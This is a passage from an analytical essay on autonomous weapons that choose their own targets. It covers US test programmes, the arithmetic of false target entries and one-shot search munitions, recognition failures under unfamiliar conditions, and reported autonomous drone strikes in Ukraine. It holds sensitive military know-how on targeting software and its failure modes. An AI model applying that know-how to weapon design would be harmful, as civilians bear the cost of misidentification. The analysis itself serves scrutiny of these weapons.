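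In March 2003, a LOCAAS found and destroyed a target by itself in the first full test of that version. That October, Lockheed Martin (2003) announced a test in Florida in which one weapon flew to an area containing its intended target and several "confuser" vehicles, picked the right vehicle, and photographed it with a camera that replaced the warhead. In another test, similar to the launcher example, a LOCAAS picked out a Scud missile launcher among tanks, according to Aviation Week's *Lockheed Martin Vought System's Low-Cost Autonomous Attack Systems (Locaas) vehicle*.

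These tests show that the weapon could find a target of an approved type, which is level 2. They provide much less evidence that it could do so safely, because each involved one weapon and a scene the testers had arranged. The weapon picked out a launcher from among tanks, which are also military targets, so the tests are little evidence that it could distinguish a launcher from a civilian lorry.

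*Powered low cost autonomous attack system* (Savage, O'Neal and Brown, 2006) reports that, after three successful flights in which the weapon found targets by itself, the AFRL programme added a two-way satellite link so that one operator could monitor and control several munitions. On 21 October 2005 a LOCAAS flew more than 40 nautical miles in about 15 minutes, searching an area and reporting what it found. An Air Force operator with a laptop redirected it to a moving target elsewhere on the range, and three simulated munitions joined the attack. The operator could also tell the weapon to break off the attack. SpaceWar's *Lockheed Martin Successfully Flight Tests Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System* (2005) describes this as the last of five successful flights, one of them with a live warhead.

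In that test, a human added the new target, so the weapon needed only level 1 to attack it. The flight showed that a link was feasible, but not that it was worth its cost and vulnerability.

### CODE

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, designed Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) as software for existing drones to use where an enemy jams radio and satellite navigation. Previously, a drone that lost contact with its operators went back to its last programmed mission. With CODE, a group of drones would share what they detected and propose a joint response, and one human supervisor would approve or reject it, according to DARPA's *CODE* programme page.

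DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes a three-week test series in Arizona in which a human commander gave objectives to up to six real and 24 simulated drones. The drones then lost communications and satellite navigation for long periods, so their supervisor could not reach them. They still searched for and engaged both planned targets and "pop-up" targets that appeared during the mission, while simulated air defences tried to stop them.

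In CODE's final demonstration, in February 2019, six RQ-23 Tigershark drones flew four runs with as many as 14 simulated aircraft. DARPA (2019) reports that they met their objectives without communications or satellite navigation. But the targets existed only in a computer, so the drones avoided the difficult problem of recognising a real vehicle under a tree. The Tigersharks also had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft that DARPA had in mind. DARPA's accounts don't give a success rate or a count of wrong targets. CODE is therefore good evidence that drones can revise a plan together without a human, but little evidence of how accurately they would choose targets in a war.

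CODE's level depends on whether the communications link is working. When it is, and a supervisor approves each attack, the drones add nothing to the target list on their own. When the link fails and they engage a pop-up target under preset rules, they are at level 2. A commander who launches the drones into jamming cannot know in advance which arrangement will apply to a given target.

DARPA ended its part in 2019 and handed the software to Naval Air Systems Command. The Navy has since tested similar functions with Hivemind, a commercial program from the company Shield AI. Southern Maryland News Net's *U.S. Navy Demonstrates AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft* reports that on 11 December 2025 a simulated fighter directed two jet-powered target drones flying under Hivemind as they defended patrol areas against two simulated enemy aircraft. The Navy then gave planners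 more say over the details in a September 2026 test. Staff wrote a plan telling an MQ-20 Avenger drone what to do and when, and the drone carried it out, according to Ceder (2026) in *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning*.

### Golden Horde

In Golden Horde, AFRL built list sharing into real bombs. It added a radio, a processor and a seeker that could detect GPS jammers to the Small Diameter Bomb, a guided bomb that glides to its target. Before each flight, planners loaded rules of engagement and a "playbook" of group behaviours, or plays, such as striking several targets at the same moment. The bombs could switch between plays when preset conditions occurred. Scott writes in *AFRL completes first Golden Horde collaborative weapon demonstration* that the system could not break its rules. But a bomb that misidentifies an object can still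 hit the wrong target without breaking any rules.

AFRL dropped 12 of the modified bombs from F-16 fighters in three flights.

| Date | Bombs | What was new during the flight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2020 | 2 | The bombs detected a GPS jammer | They chose two higher-priority targets but hit a failsafe location |
| 19 February 2021 | 4 | The bombs identified a pop-up target | They divided several targets among themselves and struck at coordinated times |
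| 25 May 2021 | 6 | A ground station sent a new high-priority target | They struck the planned targets |

On the first flight the bombs ranked the targets as intended, but the new target positions never reached the navigation system because someone had loaded the wrong software (AFRL, 2021). The bombs flew to a location that planners had chosen for such a case, so the failure did no damage. A weapon can therefore have a correct target list and still fly somewhere else.

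Engineers fixed the fault before the second flight, which AFRL presents as a full success. It was the only one of the three flights in which the bombs clearly responded to a new target they had identified themselves. According to AFRL (2021), people supplied the new target on the last flight because the aim was to show that the bombs could take orders from a wider command network. Eglin Air Force Base's *Golden Horde completes final test flight* confirms that the bombs hit each planned target.

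AFRL's *Golden Horde Colosseum* (2021) says the bombs engage only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator selected during planning, so AFRL classes them as semi-autonomous. By that description, the first and last flights were at level 1. The pop-up target on the second flight would be level 2 if the operator had selected its group but not the target itself.

How much a weapon chooses for itself depends on how large a "group" can be. The United States has long let weapons choose targets within a small group. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American aircraft dropped the CBU-105, which releases 40 small munitions that each look for an armoured vehicle. Work says one CBU-105 ideally covers an area of 1,500 by 500 feet, so a person could know roughly what was there before the attack. If planners defined a group as all the launchers in a province, the same label would cover a weapon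 that makes most of the choices itself.

After the first flight, AFRL said it did not intend to put the technology into service on this bomb. It also cancelled planned flights with decoys and moved the programme into a simulation called the Colosseum. Breaking Defense's *AFRL’s Golden Horde To Test Swarming Munitions In Digital ‘Colosseum’* reports that companies could test their own software there on digital copies of weapons.

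### Tests in 2026

Twenty-seven companies are in Swarm Forge, the Pentagon's drone swarm competition. One of them, Auterion, used three drones to hit three targets at the same time in Florida on 13 January 2026. A single operator assigned the targets and authorised the attacks, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*. In a later demonstration on a Maryland farm, an operator pointed out a tank about 200 metres away and gave each of five drones a different part of it to hit. Both tests were at level 1. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, says a human must currently confirm any target the software picks, according to RTVI, a Russian-language outlet summarising a Bloomberg report. A system could technically do the whole process without that confirmation.

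A Swedish test the same month went further. A small drone from BAE Systems Bofors, running software from the company Scaleout, found several objects on a snow-covered range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* reports that people set the limits and started the mission, and that a pilot with a working link stood by but did not intervene. This is the clearest recent example of level 2 with a real explosive. Because the link worked throughout, the test did not show how the drone would behave without one.

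Level 2 itself is much older. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, attacks radars whose positions were unknown at launch. In 1979 the US Navy fielded CAPTOR, a sea mine that listened for submarines and released a torpedo at hostile ones. Work considers the risk from CAPTOR very low because there are no civilian objects deep underwater and friendly submarines knew where the mines were. The Swedish drone's task is harder because vehicles on land are more varied and civilians use many of them.

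Larger aircraft are moving in the same direction, although their tests show less about who chooses the target. The US Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones meant to fight alongside crewed fighters. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that several flew in formation under Hivemind and practised long-range air combat in November 2026. Soon afterwards one of them, the YFQ-42A, fired a real missile at a digital target, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026). The shot proved that the aircraft could launch the missile, but not that its software can pick the target.

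Some systems build a list for purposes other than attack. In July, L3Harris (2026) announced a flight in which drones detected and analysed electronic threats without human help, and the Hivemind software steered an aircraft in response. A mistaken entry on such a list might cause a needless detour, which is far easier to accept than a mistaken strike.

Taylor (2026) reports in *Autonomy software integrated into uncrewed launched-effects system by AV* that AeroVironment is adding software to its Mayhem 10 drones for the US Army so that a group of them can search for, track and engage targets under one operator. *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, from Tom's Hardware, describes similar DARPA work on the ground, in which four robotic vehicles detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats. How much either system may do alone depends on whether the operator has to approve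 each target or only watches.

### Beyond level 2

None of these public tests shows a weapon adding a new class of target or setting its own objectives, though classified programmes may have gone further. The older designs could not easily do either, because their software compares objects with a fixed library and ranks them by values that planners supplied. If a missile truck is missing from the library, the software has no profile to match it with and no value to rank it by, so it cannot add the truck to the list, however useful destroying it would be.

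General-purpose AI models weaken this technical barrier because they can recognise many things that nobody listed and work out how those things relate to a goal. The startup Scout AI tested such a system in California. After someone entered a single command, a model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and gave tasks to smaller models on a ground vehicle and several drones. One of the drones destroyed an unarmed truck. Jacobs reports in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* that nobody intervened during the strike.

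The test still falls within levels 1 and 2, because people had provided the truck as the target and the model worked out how to reach and destroy it. But the same kind of software could be given a broader command, such as "stop missile fire on the port", and select the trucks that supply the launchers as targets. That would be level 3, and it might require changing only the command and what the weapon is permitted to attack. Scout AI says its software follows defined rules of engagement and needs at least another year of development. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who thinks the United States needs AI in its weapons to stay competitive, warns that it is hard to verify that such models behave reliably.

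## How wrong entries get onto the list

A weapon that adds missile launchers to its own target list will sometimes add a vehicle that isn't a launcher. A lookalike is a civilian or otherwise forbidden object that a weapon's software may mistake for a target, such as a long truck carrying pipes. The number of lookalikes on the list depends on how often the software mistakes one for a target and how many it sees. Most war zones contain far more trucks than missile launchers.

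### Rare targets among many lookalikes

Suppose a weapon searches a district that contains ten launchers and 1,000 lookalike trucks. Its software recognises 95 per cent of launchers and mistakes 2 per cent of trucks for launchers. On average, it adds 9.5 launchers and 20 trucks to its target list. About 68 per cent of the entries are therefore wrong, even though the software classified 98 per cent of the vehicles correctly.

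Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a target list's quality, because a program that called every vehicle a truck would be right 99 per cent of the time and find no launchers. A better measure is the share of detections that are false, which *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) calls the false discovery rate. The table shows how this rate changes in the example.

| Lookalike trucks | Share mistaken for launchers | True entries | False entries | Share of entries that are wrong |
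|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 9.5 | 20 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5 | 1 | 10% |
| 100 | 2% | 9.5 | 2 | 17% |
| 10 | 2% | 9.5 | 0.2 | 2% |

Even software that mistakes one truck in a thousand for a target produces a list on which about one entry in ten is wrong. The last two rows show the original software in places with less traffic. A weapon could pass a test on a range with a handful of other vehicles, as LOCAAS did, and still produce a list that is mostly wrong near a busy port.

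The number of similar objects a weapon encounters also separates level 1 from level 2. A weapon looking for one approved launcher near its last known position might encounter only three similar trucks, in which case about 6 per cent of its matches would be wrong. If a commander lets the same weapon attack any launcher in the district, it encounters many more trucks and is likely to mistake more of them for launchers, even though the software is no worse.

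### Looking again

A weapon that circles for half an hour may see the same truck many times. If the software adds a vehicle after any single match, and each look at any of the 1,000 trucks has an independent 2% chance of a false match, the list will contain about 96 trucks after five looks at every vehicle and about 183 after ten (1,000 × (1 − 0.98^10)). The extra looks will add at most half a launcher on average, because there are only ten to find.

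Requiring two looks to agree has the opposite effect. If errors are independent, only 0.4 trucks and about nine launchers pass both looks on average, so the share of wrong entries falls from 68 to 4 per cent. But assuming independence is optimistic, because if a crane folded along a truck's back caused the first mistake, it will probably cause the second. If half of the trucks mistaken for launchers on the first look are mistaken again on the second, ten remain on the list and more than half of the entries are wrong.

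Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, shows that different munitions' errors are related even if the only cause is that some types of lookalike are more deceptive than others. In the example, software mistakes 10 per cent of lookalikes for targets on average, but the rate ranges from 5 to 20 per cent by type. A lookalike that one munition has misidentified is more likely to be of a deceptive type, so a second munition misidentifies it 14.5 per cent of the time. The increase is modest, but the example leaves out other shared causes, such as the same light or angle of approach. Jacques recommends sending munitions from different directions to reduce this problem.

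Confirmation also makes it easier to miss a real target, because two munitions must recognise it. Jacques simulated two munitions looking for one target. Requiring the second munition to agree raised the success rate from 20 to 49 per cent when false attacks were common, but lowered it slightly, from 72 to 70 per cent, when they were rare. The simulation assumed that the two munitions' errors were independent, so the benefit would probably be smaller in practice.

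### A weapon with one shot

A search munition destroys itself when it attacks, so if it hits a truck by mistake, it cannot go on to the real target. Suppose there is one target, equally likely to be anywhere in the search area, and lookalikes are scattered at random. Let λ be the average number of false attacks the munition would make over the whole area if it could keep attacking.

After the munition has searched a fraction x of the area, the chance that it has not yet attacked a lookalike is e^(−λx). Averaging this over every possible position of the target gives (1 − e^−λ)/λ, the chance that the munition reaches the target at all. It must then recognise the target, which it does with probability p:

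chance of attacking the target = p(1 − e^−λ)/λ

This result comes from operations research, the use of mathematics to plan military and other operations. Jacques found that the field's classic work on searching for hidden objects did not cover searches where there are false targets and the searcher is destroyed when it attacks. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) derives the same formula and adds one for the chance of attacking a lookalike instead. The table applies both formulas to a munition that recognises 95 per cent of targets.

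| False attacks expected (λ) | Attacks the target | Attacks a lookalike | Attacks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| 5 | 19% | 81% | under 0.1% |
| 20 | 5% | 95% | under 0.1% |

λ is the number of lookalikes multiplied by the share that the software mistakes for targets. With a thousand trucks, an error rate of 2 per cent gives a λ of 20, and a rate of 0.1 per cent gives a λ of 1. The munition in the last row would recognise the launcher 95 times in 100 if it reached it, but it almost always hits a truck first. With ten launchers in the district instead of one, the chance of hitting a launcher rises to 32 per cent, the same as the share of correct entries in the first example.

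According to Jacques, earlier analyses found that the rate of false attacks was the most critical factor in these weapons' success, so a force has both military and humanitarian reasons to reduce it. The rate depends on the location as well as the software. It is much lower for a munition searching for a Scud launcher in a desert than for one searching for a command van near a motorway junction.

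Designers can reduce false attacks by setting the software to require a closer match, but the weapon will then miss more targets. In an example from Kish and colleagues with about 25 lookalikes in the area, the setting that hits the target most often does so 54 per cent of the time and hits a lookalike 32 per cent of the time. Capping the chance of hitting a lookalike at 20 per cent lowers the chance of hitting the target only to 48 per cent.

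They also let the setting change during the flight, which improved the chance of hitting the target by at most 3.4 per cent. Without a cap on wrong attacks, the best schedule for hitting the target accepted weaker and weaker matches towards the end, which they call a "go for broke" tactic. A designer who only maximises hits will accept too many wrong attacks, so someone has to impose a limit on them.

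### Conditions unlike the training data

In practice, the error rates, treated so far as fixed and known, depend on how closely the battlefield resembles the images used to train the software.

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tested software that identifies 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images. The software was right 96.8 per cent of the time in the kinds of scene it had trained on but only 22.8 per cent of the time in new ones, partly because it had learned to rely on the background. When Shaya blanked out the vehicles and retrained the software on what was left, it still named the right type 63 per cent of the time on the standard test. In new scenes, the background was misleading, and hiding it raised accuracy from 22.8 to 30.8 per cent.

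Naming one of 40 vehicle types is harder than telling a launcher from a truck, and confusing two models of car would not affect a target list. Another experiment is more worrying for weapons that depend on a library of profiles. The software had trained on 30 of the types at the viewing angle used in the test, but on the other ten only at an angle 45 degrees away. It misidentified almost 90 per cent of the images of those ten as one of the 30.

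Holding fire when nothing in the library matches may therefore protect unfamiliar vehicles less than it seems to. However, the test does not show how well a "no match" option would work, because the software had to choose one of the 40 types. Shaya proposes referring an image to an analyst if the library has nothing from a similar angle, but a weapon could do this only with a working communications link.

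Camouflage also makes recognition software less accurate. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues trained software at the Dutch research institute TNO to find and name 15 types of military vehicle. The software scored 86.6 out of 100 on ordinary photographs and 56.8 on photographs of camouflaged vehicles. Most of the camouflage photographs were close-ups in which the vehicle was plainly visible, so the main difficulty was telling similar types apart. Adding artificial camouflage to some of the training images raised the score to 69.9, which recovered less than half of the loss.

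Another TNO team tested recognition of 18 military vehicle types in simulated snow that covered anything from none to all of the image. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) found that adapting a general model to these vehicles raised its accuracy on clear images from 55.6 to 88 per cent. But their figures imply that, averaged over all amounts of snow, the adaptation raised accuracy only from about 30 to 32 per cent. A much larger model, without any special training, reached 88.5 per cent on clear images and about 63 per cent in snow. Better models may therefore solve part of the problem, if a weapon can carry the computer needed to run them.

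Off-the-shelf software that has not been trained on military images is poor at finding targets in military footage. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of detectors on new military footage from France and Norway. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, not identify which kind. The best scored 29 out of 100, and on a stricter measure none scored above 10 for small objects seen from the air. They lost some points for trivial faults, such as leaving a tank's gun barrel outside the box drawn around the tank. The result is a good reason to train on military images, but it does not show that software trained on them would fail.

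A weapon may also fail to detect that its accuracy has dropped. One family of methods estimates a radar detector's performance from its own outputs, without anyone checking them. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) shows that these methods tend to overestimate performance when conditions change, and proposes a more reliable method.

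Fairly small changes can ruin a list. If unfamiliar terrain cut the share of launchers recognised in the first example from 95 to 60 per cent and raised the share of trucks mistaken for launchers from 2 to 4 per cent, the list would contain six launchers and 40 trucks.

### Correct recognition, wrong entry

Software can identify an object's shape correctly and still add something to the target list that the force should not attack. In a 2020 US exercise, troops used satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The inflatable was the intended target, but in a war an enemy might put one out as a decoy, and attacking it would waste a munition and endanger anyone nearby.

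An object's use can also change while its appearance stays the same, in which case a better camera doesn't help. An army truck that carried missiles last week may be carrying food today, and the hospital in Ekelhof's example was no longer a command centre.

People are even harder to classify correctly than objects. Kayser and Pletsch (2023), in *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, point out that a person's legal status can change with context and conduct. An entry for a person can therefore become wrong in seconds, whereas the classification of a launcher usually stays the same. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, which defends autonomous weapons, accepts that some of this conduct is hard to detect. A lookout, or someone who directs mortar fire by phone, may be taking part in the fighting without carrying a weapon. The article argues that software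 can reliably recognise a soldier who lays down arms and raises both hands. Recognising that a wounded soldier can no longer fight depends much more on the weapon's distance and sensors.

### How one error spreads

When weapons share a list, one weapon's mistake can change what all the others do. In the earlier example with three weapons, adding launcher 4 to the list redirected two of them and let launcher 2 escape. If launcher 4 was really a truck, the new plan was worth 13.4 points, compared with 19.8 for the original.

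Sharing can also make a weak match appear certain. In the district with ten launchers and 1,000 trucks, a vehicle that matches once has a 32 per cent chance of being a launcher. A second, independent match raises this to 96 per cent. The AFRL design described earlier allowed munitions to attack at 90 per cent, so the second match would be enough to permit an attack.

Suppose weapon B has not looked at the vehicle and only passes on weapon A's report. If the software counts this as a second look, it calculates a chance of 96 per cent, but the true chance is still 32 per cent. To prevent this, each report must record which sensor made the observation and when, so that the software can recognise a repeat.

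Deleting a wrong entry from every weapon's list also requires communication. If one weapon correctly reclassifies the supposed launcher as a truck, any weapon that has lost contact keeps the old entry and may attack the truck.

Weapons that run the same software can also make the same mistake without communicating. Trsek (2014), in *Cutting the Cord*, warns that if machines misapply the rules of engagement, the effects could be widespread. The concession is notable because Trsek, a US Air Force pilot, supports autonomous weapons for some missions.

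### Human mistakes and narrow profiles

Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that people misidentify targets too. Trsek describes how two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in April 1994, killing all 26 people aboard. The pilots saw the helicopters and mistook them for Soviet-made Hinds. The crew of an AWACS radar aircraft knew the Black Hawks were in the area but did not tell the pilots. The helicopters' identification transponders were also on the wrong settings.

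Trsek argues that people and machines should meet the same standard, and that machines may match or beat people at identifying aircraft and tanks. The case shows that visual identification by a person is a weak safeguard, but it is less clear that a machine would have done better. Good image recognition might have distinguished a Black Hawk from a Hind, but the wrong transponder settings and the missing warning would have misled software too. Trsek acknowledges that nobody can prove what would have happened.

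In tests of Maven, the US military's system for finding targets in imagery, the software identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Software has probably improved since. Neither figure measures how often a civilian object was mistaken for a target, which is the error that matters most for the list. If software checks vehicles 100 times as fast as a person, with the same error rate, it also produces 100 times as many false entries in the same period.

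An error-prone machine would sometimes do less harm than the alternative. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* describes a hypothetical enemy command post where five to ten civilians work. A bomb would kill everyone inside. An armed drone that sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle would kill the soldiers and three to five of the civilians. The numbers are invented, but the comparison is fair if the force would otherwise drop the bomb. The comparison doesn't help justify a weapon that adds targets, because in the example a human has already chosen the command post. If a weapon mistakes a truck for an unlisted launcher, usually nobody would have attacked the truck otherwise.

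The article also argues that weapons with narrow profiles for military equipment make few mistakes, and that those mistakes are fairly predictable. If an anti-tank weapon may confuse construction vehicles with tanks, a commander can take that into account before using it near a building site. Even Kayser and Pletsch, who want a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons, worry less about a profile based on an air-defence radar's signal than about a broad one based on, for example, an object's weight.

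Wrong entries should be less common when the targets are radars, because few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar. A weapon such as Israel's Harpy therefore has few lookalikes to confuse with its target. If the software in the first example faced ten lookalikes instead of 1,000, only 2 per cent of the entries on its list would be wrong. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* concedes, however, that missiles that home on radar can hit civilian objects by mistake.

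The claim that errors are predictable is much weaker for weapons that recognise vehicles by their appearance. A commander who relied on the 96.8 per cent accuracy in Shaya's familiar scenes would have badly overestimated accuracy in the new ones. A parked missile launcher may transmit nothing, and a weapon hunting it then has to rely on appearance.

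## Weapons that chose their own targets in the Ukraine war

Drones that recognise targets by their appearance are already killing people in Ukraine. In three cases, there is reason to think that software chose at least part of what a drone attacked, with no operator watching. Ukraine reportedly tested such drones near Bakhmut in about 2024, Russia has used the V2U drone since 2025, and a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026.

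| | Bakhmut test | V2U | Zaporizhzhia strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people fixed in advance | The search area | The planned mission and, probably, the types of target | The petrol station |
| What the software chose | Everything the drones attacked | Reportedly, which objects to attack | Apparently the aim point, probably propane tanks |
| Link after launch | None | A modem in early wrecks, none in later ones | None |
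| Reported harm | Two soldiers killed, one truck hit | Attacks on civilians, with no reliable count | Three civilians killed, others wounded |
| Main evidence | A drone maker's account | Wrecks and reports of how the drones behaved | Wrecks and Ukrainian experts' reading of the software |
| Level of delegation | 2, with almost no limit on the class | Probably 2 | 1, or a very narrow 2 |

### The test near Bakhmut

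Almost everything known about the Bakhmut test comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. He described it to New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. The magazine published the story in June 2026, about two years after the test.

*Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, from the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал, gives a fuller version of Kokhanovskyy's account. During a Ukrainian counter-attack, ten quadcopters flew to a set area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar and searched for targets in what the company called "Terminator" mode. After launch, nobody could steer them or view their camera feeds. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said. Piloted drones flew over the area afterwards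 and found, in his words, "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

The people who inspected the area therefore inferred the attack from what they found. Nobody has released footage of the drones operating. Two armies were fighting there, so artillery or a piloted drone could have killed the soldiers. The inspection also could not show what the drones had missed or passed over. If each drone attacked one target, the two soldiers and the truck account for only three of the ten drones. UNIAN points out that nobody knows how well the drones chose targets compared with human pilots. Kokhanovskyy sells drones and has a stake in the test's success, but his claim is technically plausible because software could easily recognise a truck in a photograph by 2024.

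Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, writes in Salon that the drones were reportedly preprogrammed, which makes it uncertain whether they selected targets independently. If they were programmed only with the boundaries of an area, as Kokhanovskyy describes, the software selected every target within it, but if they were programmed with the positions of known targets, it selected none.

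On his account, the test was at level 2, but the area was almost the only limit because the target class included anything the software could recognise. A Ukrainian patrol or a resident who had stayed behind might also have matched it.

Ukrainian developers hesitate partly because of the risk to friendly troops. According to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, the company DevDroid makes machine guns that detect and track people automatically, but it leaves out automatic firing because software may confuse Ukrainian and Russian soldiers in similar uniforms. Ukraine's rules also require a person to confirm an attack at the final stage. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes the Bakhmut test as a one-off.

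### The V2U

The V2U is a small winged drone that carries a warhead of up to three kilograms. Investigators have taken several apart. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency published a list of parts from one, summarised in *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI*. The parts included a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that can run image-recognition software. The agency said the drone could search for and select targets by itself.

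Some V2Us also carried a mobile network modem, through which an operator could have flown them. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that drones recovered in June and July 2025 had modems, while those recovered in October and November had no equipment for outside communication. According to Телеграф's *Угроза будущего* (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who advises the government, noticed the change in September, when he examined his third wreck without a modem.

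A missing modem is good evidence that nobody chose a target during the flight, but weaker evidence that the software chose one, because the drone could also have flown to coordinates that someone loaded before launch. The Jetson computer could let the drone choose targets itself. CSIS says the V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a common image-recognition program, but how well such a program picks targets depends on its training. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat, which seems about right.

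In May 2025, according to CSIS, seven V2U drones left their planned mission after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled above them and then attacked. CSIS treats this as a sign that the drones chose targets and made decisions as a group. But V2Us recovered in the following two months still had modems, so an operator could have redirected the seven. An observer would also have to know what the drones' mission was to establish that they left it. CSIS also suggests that V2Us recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, but acknowledges that this is an inference.

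Beskrestnov has also written that V2Us attacked crowds at markets. The wrecks he examined support his claims about modems, but they cannot by themselves establish whether a person or the drone chose a crowd as the target.

In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), the expert explains that an operator can show the software of a drone like the V2U what a warehouse looks like, then tell the drone to fly in a certain direction and attack the first warehouse it sees. This is level 2 of the four, since a person chooses the class of target and the software chooses the building. Like any one-shot weapon, such a drone may hit a lookalike before it reaches a real warehouse.

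Only the people who prepared the mission would know whether the May 2025 attack was level 2 or level 3. It would be level 2 if the drones' operators had approved both people and vehicles as targets along the whole route, and level 3 if the drones had added people or vehicles to a mission that covered neither.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded. РБК-Україна's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* (2026) reported two dead and nine wounded that day. The death toll later rose to three. The dead were a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48.

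Seven weeks later, The New York Times reported that no human had been controlling the drone. Its investigation drew on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and a team that examined the wreckage. They believe operators sent the drone to that petrol station and left its software to pick the exact point to hit. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* gives the most detailed account of these findings outside the original.

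There is strong evidence that nobody was steering the drones. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that they had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that the one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals. However, Rzeczpospolita notes that a drone without an antenna might simply be following a programmed route.

The claim that the drone chose its own targets therefore rests mainly on its software. Ukrainian officials said the drone's Jetson computer was not encrypted, so experts could read its code and view its stored pictures of the terrain. They said the code showed which objects the drone had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the drone as a preprogrammed tool that had trained in virtual reality to follow particular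 objects.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. Reporters saw two unexploded Russian drones and photographed the computers inside, and Nvidia confirmed that the device in a photograph was its product. But Meduza points out that the wreck of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The interpretation of the code comes from one side in the war, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it, according to Outlook India (2026). Code can also show what a drone was able to look for without showing what it was aiming at when it hit the wall. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, said that if the findings hold up, these are the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with this kind of targeting.

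How much the software decided depends on what counts as the target. If the target was the petrol station, a person had selected it and the software chose only where to hit it, which is level 1. If each propane tank was a separate target, the strike was at level 2, but the area was only the size of a forecourt. Either way, the software decided far less than in the Bakhmut test, although the Zaporizhzhia case is now the better-known example of a machine choosing whom to kill.

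### What the operators had already decided

Someone decided to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city. That decision did most to put people in danger, and blaming onboard choice for these deaths overlooks it. It does not seem to have been an isolated decision. Local services told the newspaper that Russia had aimed drones at petrol stations, fuel pumps and propane tanks in the area, and KP.UA's *РФ знову атакувала АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026) reported on the day of the strike that Russia had hit a petrol station there "again".

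The drone's known failure was in flying. Unlike in the errors described earlier, the software did not mistake a civilian object for a military one, since the drone was apparently heading for the kind of object developers had trained the software to find. If the software had worked perfectly, the drone would have cleared the building and hit a propane tank, and the explosion might have killed more people. A drone with no recognition software, given the tank's coordinates, could have taken the same approach and hit the same wall.

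The lack of a link to a pilot mattered, because a pilot watching the video might have flown over the building, or seen people and turned away. But the pilot would have belonged to the force that chose a petrol station as its target, and might have attacked anyway. If a rule had required a human to pick the exact aim point, the force could have complied by marking a tank at the station on a satellite image the day before, and the same people would have been at risk.

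Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that nobody clearly intended these deaths because the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". This is less convincing here than it sounds, because by his own account the operators also selected a site, and an artillery crew that shells a petrol station doesn't select its victims individually either. The argument fits the Bakhmut test much better, because nobody knew what the drones would find there.

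### How common such weapons are

Nobody has a reliable count of the drones that chose their own targets in the Ukraine war. McAuliffe writes that drones with autonomous targeting or guidance appear to be a small percentage of the millions that both sides have used. Drones that choose their own targets must be a smaller share still, because her category includes target lock, where a person has already chosen the target. CSIS reports that every mass-produced version of the Molniya drone has basic AI, but the standard model's AI only follows an object that the operator has marked. A large count of "AI drones" can therefore include many whose targets were chosen by a person.

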